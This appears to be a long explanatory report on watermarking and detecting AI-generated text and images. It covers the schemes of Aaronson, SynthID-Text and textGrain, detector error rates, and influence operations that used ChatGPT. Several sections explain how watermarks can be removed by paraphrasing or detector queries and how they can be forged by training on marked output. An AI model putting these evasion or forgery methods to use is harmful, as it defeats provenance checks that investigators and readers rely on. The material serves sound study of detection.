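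The detector doesn't need the model. It rebuilds each green list from the key and the preceding token, then counts the green tokens, *g*, among the *T* tokens of the text. A text without the mark should contain about γ*T* of them, and the detector computes how many standard deviations the count is above that number:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

If γ is 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector counts 80, *z* is 4.9. About two in a million unmarked texts of this length would reach 80, assuming that their tokens are independent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when *z* is above 4. They calculate that this threshold would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

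If someone replaces the second half of the text with their own writing, the first 100 tokens still include about 40 green ones, and the new 100 include about 25 by chance. The total is 65, so *z* falls to 2.45. About 1% of unmarked texts score that high, so the result is at most a reason for suspicion. A 50-token passage with the original 40% share of green tokens also scores 2.45, because *z* grows with the square root of the length.

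Scattered edits weaken the watermark more than replacing a block does. Each green list depends on the preceding token, so changing one token also disrupts the check on the next. If someone changes half the tokens at random, only about a quarter of all tokens are both original and preceded by an original token, and *z* drops to about 1.2.

Green lists can also make the writing worse. If the model assigns a 99% probability to a right answer on the red list and 1% to a wrong answer on the green list, then δ = 2 raises the wrong answer's probability to about 7%.

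### Aaronson's keyed randomness

In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the source of randomness. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from the French AI company Mistral, explains the idea with coin tosses. A secret number can generate a sequence of heads and tails that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the number. Someone who does know it can regenerate the sequence and compare it with the observed tosses. A fair coin would match 12 tosses in a row only once in 4,096 tries on average.

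For text, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives the token. After "Please pay the attached", for example, the model might give "invoice" a probability of 60% and "bill" 15%. If the key produces 0.5 for "invoice" and 0.9 for "bill", their values are 0.31 and 0.50, so "bill" beats "invoice" despite its lower probability.

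Across many contexts, "invoice" is still chosen exactly 60% of the time and "bill" 15%. This is because −ln(*r*)/*p* has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate *p*. The word with the largest *r*^(1/*p*) is the one whose event happens first, and each event's chance of being first is proportional to its rate.

The detector recomputes *r* for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − *r*). In unmarked text each term averages 1, so 200 tokens give a total of about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have a high *r*. If every choice had been between two equally likely tokens, each term would average 1.5 and the total would be about 300, or seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

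The main drawback is that the key and the preceding tokens completely determine each choice, so the same request always produces the same answer. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's TextSeal restores some variety by choosing at random between two keys for each token. Mistral's method uses several hidden sets of keys and picks one for each request.

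### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. It samples several candidate tokens from the model and selects one through a knockout tournament, in which the key determines the winner of each match.

Suppose the model is completing "The new office is" and gives "bright" a probability of 50%, "spacious" 30% and "airy" 20%. The software draws four candidates with those probabilities and gets "bright", "spacious", "airy" and "bright" again. It then uses the key and the last few tokens to assign every word a 0 or a 1 for the first round. "Spacious" gets a 1 and the other two get a 0. In the first match, "spacious" beats "bright". The second match, between "airy" and "bright", is a tie, and a random draw picks "bright". For the final, the software uses the key to assign new values, 1 for "spacious" and 0 for "bright", so "spacious" wins and becomes the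 next word.

The detector recomputes both values for every token in a text. In unmarked text they average one half. In marked text the average is higher, because the winner of a match between two different words has a 0 only if both words do, and so has a 1 in 75% of such matches. Before the key assigns its values, each of the four draws has the same chance of winning, so the tournament doesn't favor any word overall, and "bright" is still chosen half the time.

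SynthID-Text normally uses about 30 tournament rounds. Actually running them would require more than a billion draws, so the software calculates the resulting probabilities directly. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) cites a test in which Google used the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

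### Short, factual and exact texts

All these designs work only when the model has a real choice between words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. If the model gives one word a 99% probability, all four draws in a SynthID-Text tournament will be that word 96% of the time. That word then wins whatever values the key assigns, so its values are no evidence of a watermark. With Aaronson's method, a token that was certain adds 1 to the total on average, just as in unmarked text.

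Suppose only one token in five in a factual passage is a choice between two equally likely words, and the rest are fixed. In 200 tokens, Aaronson's method adds only 20 to the expected total, which is 1.4 standard deviations. Reaching the seven standard deviations of the earlier example would take about 5,000 tokens. Computer code has the same problem because changing one term often breaks a program, although comments can be worded more freely. Short passages give the detector little evidence even when the wording can vary.

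This limitation also protects the text. A watermark that could mark "2 + 2 = 4" reliably would sometimes have to change the answer.

### Why outsiders cannot test

To anyone without the key, the word choices in a text marked by Aaronson's method or SynthID-Text look like ordinary random draws. Anthropic's key can't identify text from ChatGPT, which uses a different key and method, so someone who finds an anonymous article may need to ask every provider to check it.

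Most providers don't let the public submit texts to their detectors, because an attacker could keep editing a text and checking the result. Milis and colleagues, mostly at Meta, measured how much this would help an attacker. They used a small model to write answers of about 360 tokens and set the detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked texts. The table shows the results for Aaronson's method with a single key.

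| What the attacker can see | Mark removed by paraphrasing | Mark removed by changing 10% of words | Mark forged by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| A yes-or-no answer | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for each token | 99.9% | 72.2% | 56.3% |

Revealing a watermark detector's scores is clearly dangerous, and the paper finds that revealing one overall probability for the text is about as bad. A plain yes or no helps an attacker much less, since paraphrasing already removes most watermarks without that answer. This weakens the usual argument for keeping detectors secret. False alarms are a separate reason for caution, since people could use a public detector's mistaken results to accuse others.

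The paper proposes a compromise in which the provider watermarks text with two keys and publishes one. A forger who uses the published key raises the score for that key but not for the other, and the provider can detect the imbalance. This check caught most forgeries in the tests. Cryptographers have also designed watermarks that anyone can verify but only the provider can create. According to Milis and colleagues, those designs either fail after modest editing or are impractical for text that allows little choice of words.

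### Claude and ChatGPT in 2026

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before it deployed one. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a Wall Street Journal report from August 2024 that the method had been ready for about a year while the company debated whether to use it. A likely reason for the delay, which Willison (2024) picked out from the same report, is that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. The EU's marking requirement weakened this objection in 2026 by applying to rivals too.

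Anthropic watermarks text with a version of SynthID-Text. It applies the watermark worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way to limit it to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers text from its own products and from Claude models offered through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has extended it to older models, including Claude Opus 3. On some of these older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

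The detector for Claude's watermark is in private preview. Regulators, police, news organizations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and civil society groups in the EU can apply, along with some companies that need to check their own output. In August, The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates. Without them, a school with access to the detector can't judge how much to trust a positive result.

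OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU over the following weeks, and to let API customers anywhere turn it on for selected models. Only approved researchers and expert organizations can use the detector, which reports whether it finds the watermark but does not identify the user.

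TextGrain limits how far the key may determine each choice. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explains this with a sentence about the weather in which "warm" and "cold" are equally likely. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the probabilities are unchanged, and with any one key the model can still produce either word. Measured by entropy, a 50–50 choice contains 1 bit of randomness and a 70–30 choice 0.88 bits, so the key uses 12% of the randomness. Aaronson's method would use all of it. OpenAI sets a budget for how much textGrain may use.

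Preserving variety in this way leaves a weaker signal. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) analyze very long texts in which editing has destroyed most of the marked tokens. They prove that when the model is also nearly certain of most tokens, as in factual writing, Aaronson's mark remains detectable in some cases where textGrain's basic form does not. They construct a small example of a watermark that uses up the same amount of randomness but remains detectable, so the loss comes from textGrain's construction.

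The published detection rates for textGrain come from OpenAI's own tests, which targeted a false-positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (about 150 words) on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages (about 300 words). It did substantially worse on mathematics. For 400-token texts, 樊 reports that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

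The steep fall makes sense if the key for each choice depends on several preceding tokens. Milis and colleagues' main experiments use three, so a token keeps its mark only if it and the three before it are unchanged. Randomly changing 10% of tokens leaves about 66% of all tokens with a usable mark, and changing 25% leaves about 32%.

At these rates, a positive result from a 400-token text is fairly strong evidence of a watermark, at least for the kind of text OpenAI tested. The detector is 92 times as likely to flag a marked, unedited text as an unmarked one, and 17 times as likely after a quarter of the words have changed. A negative result means very little if someone may have edited the text, because the detector fails to flag 83% of marked texts edited that heavily, compared with 99% of unmarked texts.

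Better watermarking methods may follow. On 2 December, Mistral reported that its watermark was detectable in 91% to 95% of 256-token responses at a false-positive target of 0.1%. In Mistral's own comparison, which allowed each method a similar loss of variety, detection was better than with SynthID-Text and textGrain. Public access to detection is developing more slowly. Aaronson was "gratified" that the EU law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

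### False attribution

A genuine Claude watermark doesn't show that Claude was the author. If a person writes a report in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose its words, even though the ideas and evidence are the person's own. A school that treated the watermark as proof of cheating would punish students who wrote their own work and used Claude to translate it.

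Proofreading is less likely to leave a detectable watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up their own drafts could leave an AI watermark in them. Anthropic replies that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can exist only in the few words it changes, which may be too few to detect. But it accepts that detection can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Writers may also not know how heavily Claude edited their text, since someone who asks for a light polish can get back a substantially rewritten page.

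An attacker can also misuse a genuine watermark. Someone could have Claude write a fair profile of a politician, then add a sentence containing a false accusation. The watermark would probably survive such a small edit, so the detector would link Claude to the text even though a person wrote its most important claim. The more resistant a watermark is to editing, the easier this deception becomes.

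Attackers can forge a watermark on text that the original model did not write. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported that a team at ETH Zürich had imitated text watermarks with a success rate of roughly 80%. *DITTO* (2025) describes a way to forge a watermark without learning its key, by training a second model on the marked output of the first so that it picks up the pattern along with the writing style. A SynthID-Text detector accepted the second model's text at rates comparable to those for genuine watermarked text.

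*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes choosing one of several keys at random for each request and accepting a text only if exactly one key matches. A model trained on many marked texts tends to imitate all the keys at once, so its forgeries usually match more than one key and are rejected. The paper's text experiments covered only green-list watermarks, so they don't show that the defense would stop an attack like DITTO on SynthID-Text. The European Commission's (2026) study of text marking for the AI Act includes the difficulty of forging a mark among its criteria for reliability. Until providers publish forgery tests of their deployed systems, a match is a reason to ask how someone produced a text, but not sufficient grounds for a penalty.

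### Can any watermark resist removal?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text substantially worse.

The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good response to the original request. It also assumes that they can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from one good response to almost any other. The attacker repeatedly changes a short passage and keeps the new version only if the quality hasn't dropped. Eventually the text is close to a random choice from all the good responses. The detector can't flag most of those without also flagging many unmarked texts, so the attack has removed the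 watermark.

The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works. They also don't need a model as good as the one that wrote the text, because judging a text and rewording a sentence are usually easier than writing all of it. The method removed three published text watermarks.

The assumptions are most plausible for ordinary prose, which people can word in many ways. They are less plausible for a long technical argument, where a small change may introduce an error that the attacker can't recognize. The theorem also doesn't show that removal takes little computation, since it may require many random changes. But people rarely need this procedure in practice. In tests by Milis and colleagues, a single paraphrase without access to the detector removed Aaronson's mark from 70% of texts and a green-list mark from 90%.

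A removable watermark can still be useful if some people won't make the effort to remove it. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer straight into a report leaves the mark intact, and someone producing thousands of texts has to rewrite all of them to remove it. Checking several texts from one source also makes detection more likely. Suppose an investigator checks 20 heavily edited texts, each with a 17% chance of being flagged, as in OpenAI's test. If the results are independent, at least three will be flagged about 69% of the time, compared with 0.1% of the time for unmarked texts. This requires 400-token texts that all come from the same model, so an investigator would have to combine many social media posts for the same amount of evidence.

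Avoiding a watermark takes a determined user little extra effort, because any other language model can rewrite the text. Open models make it even easier, since a person who runs one can leave out the watermarking step, as with image generators. Google has released SynthID-Text as open source, which lets developers add the watermark if they choose to. Researchers have also tried putting a watermark into a model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can modify them.

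### Phishing, forged documents and influence campaigns

Text watermarks do little to stop phishing. A typical phishing email is only a few sentences long, too short for reliable detection, and the recipient's mail filter usually has no access to the detector. Even a perfect detector wouldn't help much, because many legitimate companies also use Claude or ChatGPT to write to their customers.

Watermarks are also poorly suited to detecting forged documents. The important parts of an invoice, contract or certificate are names, dates, amounts and standard clauses, which give the model few word choices and so leave little room for a watermark. A forger can also change the account number on a real invoice without using AI. A watermark might provide a useful lead by showing that a witness statement dated 2019 contains text from a 2026 model, but a recent AI translation of a genuine statement could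 carry the same mark.

Text watermarks are most likely to help in detecting influence campaigns, which publish a lot of text over months and may use a commercial model for convenience. A researcher with access to a provider's detector could test hundreds of articles from a network of websites and look for an unusually high share of matches. The researcher would need to compare that share with the share on similar honest websites, since many of those also use AI for drafting and translation. A match would connect the network to a model, but not to a government or a company. Finding no matches would not clear the network, because an organized campaign can afford to run an open model without a watermark on its own computers.

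## Detecting unmarked machine-written text

When a text has no watermark, or the person checking it doesn't have the right key, they can examine only the wording. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Others are trained on examples to recognize machine-written text.

### Measuring predictability

Language models choose likely words more consistently than people do, so a detector runs its own language model over a text and records the probability the model gives each word based on the words before it. In "Please pay the attached invoice by Friday", the last four words might get 20%, 60%, 30% and 25%. The detector takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, which is larger for less likely words, and averages them to get 1.18. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, here about 3.2. The perplexity would be the same if every word had been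 one of about three equally likely options.

If the sender had written "Please pay the crumpled invoice by Michaelmas", the four probabilities might be 0.01%, 20%, 10% and 0.01%, and the perplexity would be about 266. The detector would count that as evidence of a human writer.

Perplexity alone is a poor test because some human writing is very predictable. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) computed the average logarithm of perplexity for Czech texts. It was 2.14 for GPT-4o's imitations of published Czech writing and 3.30 for the human originals, but only 2.34 for thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. Flagging texts below 2.7 would separate the imitations from the originals well, but it would also flag most of the abstracts.

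DetectGPT compares a text with slightly reworded versions of itself, which might change "attached" to "enclosed" or "by" to "before". A model tends to produce wording that it rates as more probable than close alternatives, so most changes to machine-written text lower its probability. Changes to a person's text are more likely to raise its probability.

Binoculars uses two language models to allow for passages that are hard to predict whoever writes them. After "The parcel contained a", hundreds of words are possible, so even a machine's choice will have a low probability. Binoculars therefore divides the average negative log probability of the actual words by the average that one model's predictions would have under the other model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

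### Learning from examples

A trained classifier learns from many texts labeled as human-written or machine-written. Pairing each human text with a machine-written one on the same subject prevents the classifier from telling them apart by topic. According to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Pangram's developers train their classifier in rounds, using synthetic text and "hard negatives", which are human texts that are hard to classify correctly.

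Classifiers can also learn irrelevant cues. Al Ali and colleagues trained one that correctly recognized 71.6% of essays by native Czech schoolchildren as human-written. When they replaced an unusual invisible space character in the essays with an ordinary space, the figure fell to 42.4%. The character had never appeared in the training data, so the researchers suspect that the classifier had learned to treat anything rare as a sign of human writing.

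General-purpose models can now detect machine-written text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a document and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. On a sample of 860 documents, the 2024 model GPT-4o was right 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time.

### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

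In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, RoBERTa. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and product reviews. Average lengths ranged from about 80 words for Amazon reviews to 970 for novels. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set. The table shows the results when each detector flagged passages that scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

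| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The paper's headline figures are better because Jabarian and Imas also chose the best threshold for each detector and genre, knowing which passages were machine-written. With those thresholds, OriginalityAI missed less than 5% of passages in every category. But Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a buyer without that knowledge can't set it so precisely.

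Zero false positives in 1,992 passages is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%.

Desai and colleagues narrowed that range in December 2026 with a test on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English documents, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. One of the researchers works at Pangram, so this isn't an independent test of that product. However, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts or on a set of texts from recent leading models.

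The detectors could have been trained on the public collections, so Desai and colleagues also tested them on 200 stories published after their training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also tested the detectors on 1,000 new news articles, but used Pangram to identify the human-written ones, so mistakes that Pangram shares with the other detectors would not show up in the results.

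Requiring two different kinds of detector to agree reduces false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Binoculars and an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. If two detectors with independent errors each wrongly flag 5% of human pages, both will flag only 0.25%. Machine-written pages that are easy for one detector to recognize tend to be easy for the other, so requiring agreement misses fewer of them than it would if the detectors' results were independent.

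### Short, rewritten and mixed texts

Short texts give a detector less evidence. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human texts in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. Pangram caught most of the machine-written passages, but it missed 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%. The news rates are all multiples of one ninth, so there were probably only nine short news passages per model.

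Deliberate rewriting is a bigger problem. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewords text to avoid detection, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. But Pangram did far worse against other rewriting tools in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), where it missed 98.5% of rewritten AI abstracts based on 306 papers from 2013 to 2015. GPTZero missed 96%. Detectors can therefore be very reliable on text pasted straight from a chatbot but nearly useless against someone trying to avoid them.

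Results on texts with mixed authorship depend on how much editing counts as AI writing. One collection used by Desai and colleagues labels human text as AI once a model has edited it, although the lightest edits change a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram uses a stricter definition of AI assistance, so the researchers did not score it on such texts. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports that Pangram's false-positive rate is high under some definitions of AI text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT "AI", but they made many more mistakes when the researchers also counted "Mixed" as AI use.

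Even good detectors disagree on real documents. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled as AI and 500 that it had labeled as human. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI or mixed. The articles' true authorship is unknown, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

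### Unfamiliar models and other languages

A detector may miss text from a model whose output was not in its training data. Al Ali and colleagues tested Plagramme, a commercial multilingual detector, on Czech text. It missed 4% of passages by GPT-4o but 35% of similar passages by Llama 3.1, which suggests that its training data had not included text from Llama.

Their own classifier was almost perfect on the kind of published writing it was trained on, but it wrongly flagged 66% of the old thesis abstracts, compared with 4% for Plagramme. A good score in one language or genre is therefore poor evidence of how a detector will do in another. Desai and colleagues left non-English documents out of their false-positive test because some might have been machine translations, so their near-zero false-positive rates apply only to English.

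### Non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth graders. According to Al Ali and colleagues' account, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their word choices more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, reports that the detectors were much less likely to flag the Chinese students' essays after ChatGPT had improved the word choices.

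Later detectors do better, but the bias has not disappeared. Plagramme flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans'. Its scores barely correlated with perplexity, so the remaining gap must have another cause. Al Ali and colleagues found no consistent bias in Czech. Non-native writers' essays were less predictable than native children's, apparently because grammar mistakes make words harder to predict.

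Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI-generated text.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after professional editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the simplest predictability tests. Human editing raised the rate from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, a faster variant of DetectGPT, but lowered it from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE, a trained classifier. The choice of detector can therefore determine whether an honest author faces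 an accusation. The study did not include native writers for comparison or test commercial products.

### What machine authorship says about an email

Spear phishing is the use of deceptive emails tailored to particular recipients. In Heiding, Schneier and colleagues' *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), people clicked the link in 30% to 44% of emails by GPT, compared with 69% to 79% of emails that people designed using a set of expert rules. AI had caught up by the following year, when *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reported click rates of 54% for both fully automated emails and those by human experts, compared with 12% for generic ones.

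*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) also found similar results for human-written and AI-written emails in a trial at a large organization. Of 684 people who were sent an AI-written email, 87 clicked the link and 35 entered data. Clicking is only the first step of a fraud, and these trials used models that are now old. But if experts and models are about equally persuasive, recipients can't judge how dangerous an email is by knowing which of them wrote it.

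Many attackers don't use AI to write their emails. According to Channel Insider, a study by the security company Barracuda and two universities, covering February 2022 to April 2025, found AI in 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, in which the sender typically poses as a colleague or supplier. These figures are estimates, since the researchers had to rely on detectors. The study's lead author told TechRepublic, in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers mainly used AI to get past spam filters and avoid grammatical mistakes. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers seemed to be testing which wordings worked best.

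The value of flagging AI-written email depends on how many honest senders also use AI, but the study measured only unwanted mail. Suppose one email in 1,000 is an attempt at business email compromise, and AI wrote 14% of those but only 5% of honest emails. Correctly finding that AI wrote an email would raise the chance of fraud from one in 1,000 to about one in 360. If AI also wrote 14% of honest emails, the finding would leave the chance at one in 1,000, and if it wrote 30% of them, the finding would make fraud less likely.

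Honest use of AI is already common in other kinds of writing. Pangram labeled as AI-generated 770 of the 1,559 recent journal peer reviews that Desai and colleagues collected. A company that blocked machine-written email would probably lose many messages from real customers and still let most business email compromise through.

It would be more useful to know which model or person wrote an email than only whether a machine did. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But Opus 5.5 and two other leading models attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's output. An investigator who relied on style could therefore blame the wrong company.

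Claude Fable 5.2 also identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. Such identification works for people who have published a lot under their own names, so it is a greater threat to whistleblowers and anonymous reviewers than to an unknown fraudster.

### How OpenAI exposed two influence operations

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had shut down ChatGPT accounts behind two covert campaigns, one from Russia that targeted Latin America and one from Iran about the conflict between Iran and the United States.

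Most of the published evidence comes from the operators' activity in their ChatGPT accounts. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the Russian group wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and the Iranian group mainly in Persian, and that both used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Both also had ChatGPT draft internal reports about their work, from which OpenAI learned far more than it could have from the style of a published article. In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, Lautman (2026) adds that the Russian operators repeatedly asked about Politology, a known Russian influence network, though OpenAI couldn't establish that the network was behind the campaign. Antoniuk doesn't mention a text detector or explain what first drew OpenAI's attention.

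The operators exaggerated their successes and took credit for other people's work in their reports, so OpenAI compared the reports with public events. For example, the operators claimed to have posed as education officials in Peru and told schools to hold events that would make Ukraine look extremist. OpenAI confirmed that stories about such events had appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

A text detector would have missed much of the Russian campaign. Its front organization, the Social Research Center, published more than 60 articles, many containing original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly did not see the operators using its models to create campaign material. The operators did use ChatGPT for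 some forgeries, including fake leaked documents.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, which they offered to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets. A detector might have flagged some of them, but an editor could have learned more by checking whether the journalist existed. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. On a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5, the articles 4, and the comments, which were the most heavily automated, 2.

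OpenAI could see this account activity only because the operators used its service. Outsiders need other evidence. Lautman reports, for example, that investigators examining Politology found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed another Russian operation, which ran a fake think tank in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI sampled 36 articles by the think tank's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it years old. A detector could have correctly classified those articles as human-written and still missed the fraud, which a search for earlier copies would have revealed.

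## Detecting synthetic images and video

If an image or video has no watermark or credential, a detector can analyze only the picture itself. This provides much more data than a paragraph of text, since a five-second clip can contain more than a hundred frames of nearly a million pixels each. But uploads, screenshots and filters change those pixels.

### What detectors look for

When an image generator expands its compressed version of a picture into pixels, it repeats the same arithmetic at regular intervals, which can leave a faint periodic pattern. People can't see it, but software can find it by measuring how much of the picture's detail repeats at each spacing. Other detectors examine color statistics or fine noise. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Simplicity Prevails* that such traces identified early generators well but became unreliable once diffusion models, which leave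 different traces, became dominant. A later method has a diffusion model rebuild the suspect picture. The model usually rebuilds synthetic pictures more accurately than photographs, so a close match is evidence of a fake.

A face swap leaves other clues because most of the frame is genuine. The software finds the face, replaces it with a generated one that has another person's features, and blends the edges into the surrounding skin. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) describes a detector that looks for misplaced facial features, a blending boundary, mismatched color, and a difference in fine detail between the face and its surroundings. Its developers trained it without deepfakes, by blending each ordinary photograph with an altered copy of itself. A detector that depends on the blending boundary cannot identify a video that a model generated entirely,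 because such a video has no blending boundary.

Synthetic images can also contain larger-scale errors in lighting and geometry. If one lamp lights a scene, straight lines drawn from each shadow through the object that casts it should meet at the lamp. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that uses one network to detect uneven lighting and mismatched compression between a face and its background, and another to detect impossible details such as melting accessories. These faults survive compression better than pixel traces, but many pictures contain no usable shadows, and a good generator may avoid these mistakes.

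In video, detectors can also examine motion. A generated face may flicker or change shape slightly from frame to frame, and some detectors measure how each pixel varies over time. If the video has sound, software can compare the speech with the speaker's mouth movements. Lips have to close for "p", "b" and "m", so an open mouth on those sounds suggests that someone has altered the picture or the soundtrack. Dubbing and a delayed connection cause the same mismatch in recordings that aren't meant to deceive.

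### Classifiers built on pretrained vision models

A newer kind of detector starts from a large vision model that its developers trained on huge numbers of pictures for general use. The model turns a picture into a list of numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, that describes its content and appearance. The detector's developers leave the model unchanged and train only a final step, called a linear probe, which computes

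score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

Training on labeled real and synthetic pictures sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. One version of Meta's DINOv3 produces 1,024 numbers, so the probe learns only 1,025 values. No one specifies in advance which artifacts to look for, such as seams or periodic patterns.

Zhou and colleagues trained probes only on genuine pictures and the output of one old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested them on four collections from social media and internet forums. The DINOv3 probe was right 94.0% of the time, averaged over real and fake pictures. Ten of eleven published detectors scored between 52% and 64%, and the other scored 85%. Most of them failed by missing fakes. On one collection, a detector called NPR correctly identified 99.9% of the genuine pictures but only 4.6% of the synthetic ones.

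A probe on the previous version, DINOv2, scored just 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues think the newer models do better because they were trained on web pages that already contained many AI pictures. A model also trained on captions may even have linked such pictures to words like "AI generated". *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) supports this idea, reporting that starting a probe from text descriptions of real and AI-generated pictures raised its average score on nine collections from 84.8% to 92.9%.

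These probes are much less accurate when only a small part of a photograph is synthetic, because they rely on numbers computed from the whole image. Heavy compression and photographing the image on a screen also reduce their accuracy.

### DF26: people and detectors on recent video

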